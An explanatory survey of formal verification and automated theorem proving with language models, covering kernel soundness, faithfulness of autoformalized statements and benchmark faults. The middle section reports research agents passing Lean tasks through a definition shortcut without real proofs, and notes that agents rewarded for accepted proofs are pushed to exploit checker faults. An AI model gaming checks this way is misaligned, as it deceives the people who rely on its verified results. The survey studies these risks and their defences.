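# Learned and random components in formal verification and automated theorem proving

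## What a machine-checked proof establishes and where chance enters

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or other system meets a stated requirement. Automated theorem proving is the neighbouring field in which programs search for proofs, whether of software properties or of ordinary mathematics. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2018) traces the subject back to Gottlob Frege's nineteenth-century formal logic and to the proof-checking systems that Nicolaas de Bruijn, Robin Milner and others built from the 1960s onwards. Most of the work now happens in proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Users write statements and proofs in an exact language, and a small component called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof.

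People used to supply nearly everything that went into a proof assistant. Language models now draft formal statements, write proofs and sometimes check whether a statement matches the question it is meant to formalize. Some of the systems being verified contain neural networks, and some of the algorithms use randomness. The kernel's verdict is still exact, but stating precisely what it establishes takes some care.

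### Axioms, rules and derivations

A formal statement is a claim in a notation with a fixed grammar and an exactly defined meaning. An axiom is a formal statement that the system takes as given. An inference rule permits a new statement to be added when earlier statements have a certain shape. For instance, one rule permits writing φ after "φ and ψ". A derivation is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by an inference rule, and a theorem is the last line of a derivation. Checking a derivation only requires comparing the shapes of symbols, so a program can do it line by line without understanding the subject. In principle, it can check a derivation of any finite length. Paulson mentions a 200-terabyte proof that Heule and Kullmann generated to settle an open problem in combinatorics.

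Derivations are useful because a sound proof system derives only true statements. Suppose that every axiom is true and that every rule preserves truth, meaning that true premises always give a true conclusion. The first line of a derivation is true because it is either an axiom or the conclusion of a rule that needs no premises. Each later line is either an axiom or follows from earlier true lines by a rule, so every line is true, including the last.

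A machine-checked proof establishes that the theorem holds if the axioms hold and the rules preserve truth. It does not establish that either condition is met. Frege's system is the standard warning. It let every property define a set, and Bertrand Russell showed that the property "is not a member of itself" then defines a set that belongs to itself exactly when it does not. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a correct proof checker for Frege's system would have accepted a derivation of 0 = 1.

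Lean adds three standard axioms to its basic rules. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), explains them roughly as follows. First, propositions that imply each other are equal. Second, objects linked by an equivalence relation become equal in the quotient, which is how one builds the integers from pairs of natural numbers. Third, one can pick an element of any nonempty type without saying which. Users can add other axioms, but according to Lean's documentation, the system cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent. Readers can use one command to print every axiom a theorem depends on.

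### The sum of two odd numbers

Take the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even. To formalise it, someone has to decide what "number" and "odd" mean. In Adam Mickiewicz University's *odd_add_odd*, an entry in a collection of checked theorems, the numbers are those of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication), and an odd number is one of the form 2a + 1. In symbols the statement is

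$$\forall m\,\forall n\,\big[\,\exists a\,(m = 2a+1) \rightarrow \big(\exists b\,(n = 2b+1) \rightarrow \exists c\,(m+n = 2c)\big)\big].$$

The proof takes ten short instructions. The first four fix arbitrary numbers m and n and assume that both are odd. Two more unpack the assumptions: there is some x with m = 2x + 1 and some y with n = 2y + 1. The seventh names the number c that the conclusion asks for, namely x + y + 1. The last three substitute and simplify, using laws of arithmetic that the collection has already established, until the two sides of

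$$(2x+1)+(2y+1) = 2(x+y+1)$$

agree, and the kernel accepts.

Only the seventh instruction needs an idea. If someone wrongly guesses x + y, the remaining steps have to show that (2x + 1) + (2y + 1) equals 2(x + y). This is false, so the steps produce no derivation and the kernel accepts nothing. The result is the same whether the guess came from a student, a random number generator or a language model.

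A proof checker can accept a theorem whose statement contains a mistake. Omitting the "+ 1" from both hypotheses turns the formula into a true theorem about even numbers, with an equally good proof using c = a + b, and only the theorem's name would still mention odd numbers. Even the correct version might cover less than a casual reader assumes, because it applies only to natural numbers. The result for −3 and 5 needs another theorem.

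### Why the axioms need support from outside

A proof assistant cannot establish that its own axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction can be derived from them. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In the version given in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, no sufficiently strong, axiomatizable and consistent theory can prove its own consistency. "Axiomatizable" means in effect that a program can list the axioms, and a modest amount of arithmetic is strong enough. McGill University's *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* notes that an inconsistent system proves everything, which would include its own consistency, so such a proof would be poor evidence anyway. Confidence in the axioms therefore has to come from a stronger theory (which then needs support of its own), from long use without a contradiction, or from the judgement that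 the axioms describe something real.

For Lean one can say fairly precisely what that outside support is. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if a certain set theory is: ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinities too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that this is less reassuring than it sounds. If ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and hardly anyone would believe a statement because the enlarged theory proves it. So they prove something finer. A sentence about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers is provable in Lean exactly when it is provable in that set theory. A mathematician who accepts the set theory and meets a Lean proof of the twin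 prime conjecture should then accept the conjecture. (They checked one direction of the equivalence in Lean. The direction this mathematician needs is the other one, which they argue on paper.)

Gödel's theorem still allows a proof assistant to verify a checker for its own logic. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a second checker for Lean in Lean itself and proved parts of the kernel correct. Such a proof concerns whether a program follows the rules, and a program can do that even if the rules are inconsistent.

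### From an intention to a result in use

The derivation is one part of a longer process. Someone wants to settle a theorem, for example, or ensure that a program has some property. A person or a model writes a formal statement meant to capture that intention. A search for a proof follows, and the kernel checks whatever the search finds. An author then publishes a claim in ordinary language based on the check, and other people rely on that claim. The kernel checks only the formal statement and its proof, not the steps before or after.

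*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated most of this chain for competition mathematics. One language model works out an answer in ordinary mathematical prose. Another turns the problem and the answer into a Lean statement, and a judging model decides whether that statement is faithful to the original problem. A further model writes the proof, which Lean checks. If the check fails, the judging model decides whether to send the attempt back for new mathematics or only for repairs to the Lean code.

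It is easy to neglect what comes before and after a machine-checked proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) notes that formal statements are hard to read, and that a specification (the formal statement of what a system must do) is a requirement only if it is written before the code; otherwise it is a description. A theorem submitted for publication can be correct but of no interest. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. A proof's assumptions may also fail in use. Cook, who did some work for Amazon's drone program, recalls in *Automation and Validation* formally verified collision-avoidance software whose guarantee assumed two objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude.

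### When a fallible component proposes and the kernel decides

A language model that writes proofs is a random process and often produces wrong ones, but this does not make the check less reliable. If the checker and the axioms are sound, the checker never accepts a proposed proof of a false statement. The probability of a false statement being accepted is therefore zero, whatever distribution the proofs come from. Milner built his Edinburgh LCF system of the 1970s on this principle. Only a small core could create theorems, so, as Paulson puts it, no user's automation, "however faulty", could make the system proclaim an invalid theorem.

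The proposer's error rate affects how long it takes to find a proof. If each attempt succeeds with probability r and the attempts are independent, at least one of n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Leang and colleagues measured plain resampling of this sort. It solved 29 of the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American competition, but only one of the six at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where r was presumably close to zero. Feeding the error messages back to the models solved all six. In the one AIME failure, the model had started from a wrong answer, so the statement was unprovable and further attempts could not succeed.

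The same design works for other unreliable tools, such as SMT solvers, which automatically decide whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. When a solver returns "satisfiable", it can supply values that make the formula true, and anyone can check them. An "unsatisfiable" answer alone gives users nothing to check, so they have to trust the solver. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, also has the solver write a certificate, which records its reasoning, and accepts the answer only if a verified checker accepts the certificate. Philipp found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from four solvers, including the widely used z3. A fifth solver produced valid proofs, but they refuted a different problem from the one it had been given.

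All of this assumes that s stays fixed while the search runs. If the component searching for a proof can also edit the statement or its underlying definitions, the kernel's guarantee applies to the edited version. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a case in which a group of research agents passed 34 of 71 Lean tasks through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof. Philipp's system guards against this by freezing each specification after review and rejecting the implementing agents' attempts to change it, though the frozen specification may still be wrong.

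### When a fallible component decides

If a language model judges a proof and no kernel checks it, a false statement can be accepted. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports a trial in which GPT-5 judged 48 model-written proofs of two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. It judged 41 of the 48 correctly, even though every proof it accepted was flawed. Neither giving it a correct solution for comparison nor taking a majority vote over five judgements eliminated these false acceptances.

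Retrying also becomes a risk when the judge can accept flawed proofs. Suppose it accepts them at a rate f, and a generator that never finds a correct proof keeps submitting. If the verdicts are independent, which is probably not quite true, the chance that the judge accepts at least one flawed proof in n tries is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. This is the resampling formula again, but here more attempts raise the chance of an error. At a rate of 7 in 48, that chance is about 79% after ten tries.

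GPT-5 is now an old model, but newer work has found similar results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 20 models grade olympiad solutions into which people had inserted errors. Two human experts had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, and no model agreed with the experts that closely. The test set had only 48 solutions to six problems.

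Magenta combines the two arrangements. The kernel checks the proof and a learned judge assesses whether the statement is faithful, so Leang and colleagues call the output a "soft certificate". Without the judge, the system returned proofs for 11 of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, and 5 of them certified a wrong answer, a false-certificate rate of 45.5%. With the judge, it returned proofs for 19 problems, none with a wrong answer. The effect is large, but zero wrong answers in 19 is still compatible with an underlying rate above 10%, and the rate doesn't count unfaithful statements that happen to have the right answer.

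When a randomized test decides whether to accept a claim, a proof can sometimes bound its probability of error. A learned judge's error rate is known only from measurements on a set of examples, with no guarantee that later examples will resemble them.

### When the theorem is about a probability

A proof assistant can also check theorems about chance without using randomness itself. Joe Hurd formalised probability theory to verify algorithms that toss virtual coins. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) proves a bound on how far a learned model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. It also lists later machine-checked work by others, including tail bounds for randomised programs and convergence proofs for reinforcement learning. The checked results in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) include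 a lower bound on the probability that a randomised search algorithm succeeds. The proof of that bound is exact, although any single run of the algorithm may still fail.

The uncertainty in such a theorem usually lies in its hypotheses. *The verifier side of speculative window decoding* (2026) concerns how far a fault can spread in a decoder, a program that corrects errors in noisy data. Lean checks that the chance of some path consisting entirely of faults is at most the number of paths times qᵐ, where q bounds the chance of a single fault and m is the length of a path. It also checks that the chance of the damage spreading beyond a window of width W is at most B·q^W for a constant B, provided that spreading requires such a path. The theorem assumes this condition as an explicit hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from measurements. A simpler claim without probabilities, that a small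 disturbance always stays within a fixed distance, turned out to be false under noise.

### Whether the outputs are always certain

An accepted proof makes its formal statement certain, provided that the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is the set of axioms, software and hardware that the check relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes what remains to be trusted under the strictest procedure it recommends. In that procedure, a person writes the statement in a trusted file, a comparison tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, and both the kernel and an independent checker replay it. One must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the comparison tool and the isolation work, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the trusted file contains no mistakes.

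Cook thinks the last of these is the usual source of trouble, because a false result would get through only if the error in its proof happened to exploit an unknown fault in the checker. It is far more likely that someone is proving the wrong thing. This seems right for a search whose errors are accidental. It is less reassuring for an agent trained to get proofs accepted since, as Philipp points out, that training rewards finding the fault.

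We can conclude much less from a rejection than from an acceptance. The statement may be false, it may be true with a proof that nobody has found, or, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, it may be one that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. The verdict "not certified" in Philipp's system therefore carries no claim about the statement.

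## Writing the formal statement

To state formally that the sum of two odd numbers is even, an author must decide which numbers the claim covers and what "odd" means. Every formal statement requires such decisions, and Lean checks few of them. It checks that each name refers to something and that the types match, which rules out errors such as adding a number to a set. A statement "compiles" if it passes these checks. It then has an exact meaning, though perhaps not the one its author intended.

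### By hand and by model

To formalize a textbook exercise in Lean, a person declares the variables and gives each a type, such as natural number or real number. They then find the concepts they need in Mathlib, Lean's community-built library of mathematics, write the hypotheses and the conclusion, and put the word "sorry" where the proof would go. Much of the difficulty comes from what the book doesn't state. An exercise about a group of matrices assumes that the matrices have inverses, and a problem about a sequence may start counting at 1 where Lean starts at 0.

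A language model can write the formal statement in one pass or work as an agent with tools. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) built such an agent around GPT-5.2. It can get a draft from a specialized translation model, look up names in Mathlib, search the web and compile its statement to see Lean's error messages. In one run it looked up two spellings of a name for constant polynomials, apparently found neither, and expressed the condition through the polynomial's degree instead. A run ends when the statement first compiles, when the agent declares success, or after 24 steps. The prompt includes an instruction to check faithfulness before finishing, but nothing enforces it.

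Error messages help only with names and types, and not always with those. If a writer mistypes a name, a Lean feature called auto-implicit may treat the misspelling as a new variable, so the file still compiles. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) recommends switching the feature off whenever a model writes the code.

### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

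The extreme value theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three Lean versions of it, and all three compile. In ordinary notation, with K a compact set of real numbers and f a function continuous on K, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{(A)}\quad & K \neq \emptyset \;\rightarrow\; \exists x \in K\;\forall y \in K\;\, f(y) \le f(x)\\
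\text{(B)}\quad & \exists x \in K\;\forall y \in K\;\, f(y) \le f(x)\\
\text{(C)}\quad & K \neq \emptyset \;\rightarrow\; \forall y \in K\;\exists x \in K\;\, f(y) \le f(x)
\end{aligned}$$

Version A is the theorem. In it, a single point x has a value at least as large as that at every other point.

Version B is false because it omits the condition that K is nonempty. The empty set is compact and every function on it is continuous, but it contains no point x at which a maximum could occur.

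Version C swaps "there is an x" and "for all y", so x may depend on y. Taking x = y proves it, because f(y) ≤ f(y). The proof uses neither compactness nor continuity. A prover would find it immediately, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

The error in version B is at least detectable, because every attempt to prove the statement will fail. Version B is the literal translation of the English sentence, which doesn't mention that K is nonempty. Mathematicians supply that condition without thinking. Even version A is narrower than the English, because compact sets also exist in spaces much more general than the real line. Whether a formal statement is faithful therefore depends partly on how competent readers interpret the original, and they sometimes disagree.

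### How statements go wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sorted the faults they found in five Lean benchmarks, which are collections of formal problems for scoring theorem provers. Most of the examples below come from their catalogue.

A missing hypothesis can make a statement false. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench is to prove that the segments between 997 distinct points in the plane have at least 1991 different midpoints. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct, so all 997 could be the same point, which gives only one midpoint.

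Leaving out a condition can also make a statement too easy. One exercise is to prove that, for some prime p dividing 312, a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p dividing 312). The Lean version didn't require p to be prime, so p = 1 works trivially. Other omissions do no harm. In an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook, the Lean version drops the assumption that a vector space V is finite-dimensional. The claim only requires a subspace complementary to the null space of a linear map, and with the axiom of choice (which Lean assumes) every subspace has a complement. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the exercise and still true, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues list finite-dimensionality as a hypothesis that the theorem needs.

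Formalizers also drop whole parts of a problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs. Several widely used Lean versions contain only the inequality. Problem 6 of the 1981 Olympiad is to find f(4, 1981), where f is a function defined by three rules. The goal in its Lean version is a recurrence from which one could compute that value.

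The wrong domain can be a matter of a single number. A problem in the benchmark FormalMATH concerns a sequence that satisfies

$$\sum_{d \mid n} a_d = 2^n$$

for every positive integer n, and asks for a proof that n divides aₙ. The Lean version imposes the condition on all natural numbers, and in Lean these include 0. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. No sequence meets the condition. The statement is therefore vacuous, meaning that it is true only because its hypotheses can never hold together, and one can prove it without any number theory.

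Another formal statement was vacuous because it expressed "minimal" incorrectly. A CombiBench problem describes an infinite word with minimal period N. The formalizer wrote that the word has period N and that no smaller natural number is a period. But 0 is always a period, since shifting a word by zero places changes nothing, so the hypotheses contradict each other. A model's proof derived this contradiction and never addressed the intended problem. Excluding only periods strictly between 0 and N fixes the statement.

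Lean's own conventions can also change what a statement means. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns default values where an operation would normally be undefined. On natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. On the real numbers, 2/0 = 0 and the square root of −1 is 0. One FormalMATH problem compares the set of numbers a² + 1 with the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. For b = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the second expression gives 2, 1, 2, 5, 10, and the first set lies inside the second, as stated in the problem. The Lean version uses natural numbers, where b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1 to 4, so the values are 5, 5, 5, 5, 10. The second set no longer contains 2, and the inclusion holds only in the opposite direction.

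Division of whole numbers rounds down, which causes similar trouble. The smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5, but in one Lean version both fractions are natural-number divisions. There 1/2 rounds down to 0, and so does n/9 for every n below 9, so the smallest solution is 9.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent formalized the claim that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The agent wrote the conditions down almost word for word. But Mathlib assigns the inverse 0 to every matrix that has no inverse, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions without containing the identity. For n = 1, this is the convention that 1/0 = 0. One of three human reviewers gave the translation ten out of ten.

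Sometimes the formalizer isn't to blame. A problem in the benchmark ProverBench states that the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ with u = y − 2x. Substituting for y turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so x and u should change places. (The Lean version also forgot to say what u is.)

### What the benchmark audit counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over 13 released versions of the five benchmarks, 10,318 entries in all. For most hazards, the check works in two steps. For example, it finds a division, then tries to prove from the hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero. It reports a finding only if the proof attempt fails. The run produced 4,833 findings. The checkers mechanically certified a serious fault in 398 of them, such as a counterexample, contradictory hypotheses or an unsound axiom.

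Dividing 4,833 by 10,318 does not give an error rate. The 13 versions overlap heavily: seven are versions of miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems, and one is a subset of another. A single statement can also set off several checks. Some warnings may be harmless because the condition that rules out the bad case is somewhere the checker doesn't examine. Of 55 ProverBench warnings that the researchers labelled by hand, 42 were real issues.

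About half of the certified figure appears to come from one practice in one benchmark. The checkers found 199 axioms in ProverBench, which are claims that its files assert without proof when they should pose them as problems. A prover can "solve" an item by citing such an axiom. This is a serious defect, but it is different from a false statement. The findings may well also understate the faults, because arithmetic checks cannot detect that half of an olympiad problem is missing.

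Faulty statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two provers solved none of the faulty versions, which had no proofs. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Weakened statements raise scores instead, and the provers Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested scored lower on a human-corrected edition of the ProofNet benchmark than on the original. The two effects may partly cancel, which makes an overall pass rate hard to interpret.

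Papers often fail to record which version of a benchmark they used, and even a correct revision can change the task. The first version of ProofNet spelled out what a perfect set is because Mathlib had no definition of one. A later version uses the definition that Mathlib has since added. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, but a Lean proof can't switch between them until that equivalence has been proved.

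### How often a compiling statement is faithful

Zhang and colleagues measured how often models make the kinds of error found in the audit, using a fixed set of 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks: 97 from algebra, 63 from topology, 48 from real analysis and 19 from complex analysis. None came with a reference translation, and several Lean statements could be faithful to the same sentence.

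The test covered eight systems: two general models writing in one pass, three models trained to formalize statements, two trained mainly to prove theorems, and the GPT-5.2 agent. A statement was accepted if it compiled and if two judging models from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

People then checked the judges. One expert scored a random sample of the agent's statements and confirmed 67 of 70 that both judges had accepted. Three reviewers, who did not see the judges' grades, went through all 67 of the agent's compiling statements that the rule had rejected. The majority agreed with the rejection in 54 cases and found the other 13 faithful. The same three reviewers also scored the output of Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, on a random sample of statements. There the rule agreed with the human majority in 54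 of 59 cases. Of the 46 statements it accepted, the majority confirmed 44. The rule thus rarely accepts an unfaithful statement and fairly often rejects a faithful one. (Two of the four people involved are authors of the paper, and the majority was wrong at least three times, as later checks in Lean showed.)

The agent's statements compiled in 198 of 227 cases (87.2%), but the rule accepted only 131 (57.7%). The table gives both figures for all eight systems, and its last column shows how much of the gap between them consists of real translation errors. That column uses the human majority verdict for the agent and, for the other systems, a review by two newer models, first Claude Opus 5.5 with access to Lean and then GPT-6.1 Sol.

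| System | Compiled (%) | Accepted (%) | Gap (points) | Real translation errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2 | 57.7 | 29.5 | 23.8 |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 33.6 | 12.4 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Goedel-Prover | 20.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| Herald | 21.6 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| Kimina-Prover | 11.1 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| StepFun-Formalizer | 20.3 | 13.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
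| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one attempt | 28.6 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The agent has both the largest gap and by far the most accepted statements. Most systems with a small gap in this table seldom produce anything that compiles.

One of the agent's errors produced a condition that looks right but is always true. The source's condition for a complex function g on a region Z to have a logarithm is that g is never zero and maps every loop in Z to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The agent's version of the second part requires only that for every loop γ there is some loop that can shrink to a point, and that loop need not be the image of γ under g. A constant loop always meets this requirement, so the formal statement implies that every nowhere-zero function has a logarithm. The function g(z) = z on the plane without the origin is a counterexample.

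Zhang and colleagues also switched the agent's tools on and off in all eight combinations to find the source of the gap. Averaged over the combinations, access to Lean's error messages raised the share of compiling statements by 49.3 points and the share of accepted ones by 27.2. The 22.1-point difference reflects statements that compiled but failed the judges. An agent told to remove errors can do so by changing what the statement means, which the compiler does not detect. Statements from long runs were also less likely to be accepted. When the agent had error messages, the rule accepted 82.9% of statements from runs of one or two steps, against 11.5% from runs of 19 to 24 steps.

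### Newer translators and an older judge

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to two models released after the judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models worked without tools, and 94.3% and 96.0% of their statements compiled, respectively. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's statements. One-shot GPT-5.2 had reached 20.7% under the same judge. The textbooks are public, so both newer models may have seen them in training.

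GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of the compiling statements written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The two-model review classified only four of these as translation errors, one by GPT-6 Astra and three by Claude Opus 5.5. It attributed 32 to mistakes by the judge, 11 to defects in the textbook statements and 7 to a mixture of both. Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own work, however. The review also misses about one in six errors, having found 47 of 57 in rejections that people had already labelled. Nine of the judge's inconsistencies can be shown without a reviewer, because GPT-5.2 accepted one model's statement and rejected the other's even though Lean proved the two equivalent. In one of these cases the statements were identical word for word, and GPT-5.2 graded them 10 and 2.

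The remaining errors are harder to spot than a missing hypothesis. In the clearest example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to count the different group structures on a set of n elements. Lean compared the structures using the set's default multiplication instead of each structure's own, so it treated them all as the same and the count came out as 1.

Why rejections mean less for a better translator is a matter of arithmetic. Let e be the share of a system's compiling statements that are unfaithful. Let m be the share of unfaithful statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. Then the share of rejections that are real errors is

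$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}.$$

With m and f both at 10%, 79% of the statements the judge rejects are wrong if the system gets 30% of its compiling statements wrong. If the system gets only 1% wrong, that share falls to 8%, so the same judge rejects mostly correct statements.

The four errors in 54 rejections do not show how many of the accepted statements are wrong. GPT-5.2 accepted 189 statements from each model, 378 altogether, and nobody reviewed them. If 2% were unfaithful, that would make seven or eight errors, more than the review found among the rejections. There is a case for optimism, because the corresponding share of errors among accepted statements is

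$$\frac{em}{em+(1-e)(1-f)},$$

which falls to about 0.1% when e is 1% and the other rates stay at 10%. But nobody has measured m for these models. The errors they still make could be just the ones that GPT-5.2 overlooks.

### When the input is false

A translator should also reproduce mistakes, because someone who formalizes a model's reasoning steps to check them wants a false step to become a false statement. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* with steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as valid. They altered each step to make it very probably invalid, had eight systems translate both versions into Lean, and ran a prover that tried to prove or refute each translation. They call it error induction when a valid step becomes a statement that the prover refutes, and silent correction when an invalid step becomes a statement that it proves.

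In one of their examples, the alteration changed 45 to 51 in a step about a number x with 3ˣ = 5. The Kimina formalizer made x a real number in the original step but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis is impossible and the false claim becomes provable.

All four systems trained specifically for formalization showed high rates of silent correction, and the better they were at preserving valid steps, the more often they corrected invalid ones. Perhaps they were trained mostly on true theorems and so learned to treat provable statements as good translations. The four general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus) made silent corrections considerably less often.

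Failing this test is strong evidence of unfaithfulness, provided the altered step really is invalid, but passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness. As Cornish and colleagues point out, a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would pass every time. They call this third kind of failure semantic drift, and a prover alone cannot detect it.

Nine of the 227 textbook statements in Zhang and colleagues' set are false as written, though no one made them false on purpose. Two concern the compactness of a product of two spaces and fail when one space is empty, much like version B of the extreme value theorem. GPT-6 Astra translated these two literally, and Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing condition. Either choice is defensible. GPT-5.2 scored the literal translations 10 and rejected the repaired ones, but it did the reverse on another false statement.

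### Testing a statement before trusting it

The test that takes the least effort is a search for counterexamples. A program tries small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, and looks for a case in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. A second check tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which would show that the statement is vacuous. Success in either check is conclusive. Failure is only weak evidence that the statement is correct, since most textbook statements concern functions or spaces that no program can list. The search also cannot find anything wrong with version C of the extreme value theorem, because that version is true.

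A person can check a formal statement by proving small sanity theorems about it. For a definition, one proves that it holds where it should and fails where it shouldn't, such as that 3 is odd and 4 is not. For a list of hypotheses, one exhibits an object that satisfies them all. Anyone who had tried this with a word of minimal period 3 would have run into the problem with period 0. These tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and they are better at checking definitions and hypotheses than conclusions. A suspiciously easy proof can also be evidence that the statement is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recall that Aristotle settled Erdős problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had intended, and that nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

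In back-translation, a model translates the formal statement back into prose, and a person or another model compares the result with the original. This catches swapped quantifiers if the model translates accurately. It works less well for errors caused by Lean's conventions. A model describing the matrix statement above would probably write "closed under inverses", which matches the source exactly and hides the error.

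Mohammad and Sheikh compared several of these tests on pairs of English and Lean statements, and used fixed rules to introduce errors into many of the pairs. When each method was set to wrongly flag about 3% of faithful statements, compiling alone caught 11.4% of the faulty ones, trying to prove them caught 41.2%, back-translation caught 58.9% and a model judge caught 63.3%. Their own method, which caught 89.6%, generates related claims that the English sentence should imply or that should imply it, then checks whether the Lean statement has the same relations to those claims. These figures warrant some caution because they come from a workshop paper, the 41.2% is listed under compiling in the abstract but under provability in the results table, and errors introduced by rules may be easier to find than those that models produce.

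How well a model judge performs depends on its instructions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six specific kinds of fault in 92 problems. It found 91% of the known faults, but only 24% of its fault reports were correct. Zhang and colleagues told their judges not to be picky, and the judges made few false acceptances but many needless rejections on statements from the strongest translators. They also gave GPT-5.2 the Mathlib definitions that each statement uses, which ought to help with problems like the matrix inverse. But among 16 statements that people considered faithful and the judges had rejected, GPT-5.2 accepted the same eight with and without the definitions. Two judges are safer than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In this study, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 98.7% of the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, so adding a second judge removed very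 few.

If a trusted formal statement already exists, one can check a new statement against it by searching for a Lean proof that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues compared 40 translations that their expert had confirmed with other accepted translations of the same sentences. The search proved 113 of the 183 pairs equivalent, including all 46 written in essentially the same way but only 67 of the 137 written differently. The remaining 70 pairs may or may not be equivalent.

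Provable equivalence, however, is far too weak a test for theorems, because any two provable statements imply each other. Versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are both provable, so Lean will accept a proof that they are equivalent. Version C therefore meets Mohammad and Sheikh's definition of a faithful statement, which is one provably equivalent to what competent mathematicians would write. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by limiting the proof search and requiring the proof in each direction to use the statement it assumes, so that a successful proof usually means the two statements are close in form. They still treat such a proof only as supporting evidence, because two statements can be true in the same circumstances and make different claims.

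Checks based on related claims can miss similar errors. Mohammad and Sheikh report that their method passed a translation of the theorem that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective, even though the translation used monoids in place of groups. A monoid is like a group, except that its elements need not have inverses. They class this as a difference of convention that related claims cannot expose, and they use a separate comparison of types to flag it. But the change can make the theorem false, at least if the homomorphism starts from a monoid. For example, the map that sends a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b has trivial kernel, because it sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it is not injective, because it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A search over small cases could have found this counterexample.

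The remaining method is expert review, which supplies the labels used to evaluate the other methods. It is slow, and the experts disagree. On Aristotle's statements, pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases. Some disagreements were about what a translation must state explicitly. Two of three reviewers rejected a translation of "this map is an injective homomorphism" because it stated only that the map is injective and left "homomorphism" to the map's type. Other disagreements came from oversights. One translation about infinite series used Mathlib's notion of a sum, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence, although the source did not assume it. Both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted the translation, and a later check in Lean exposed the error.

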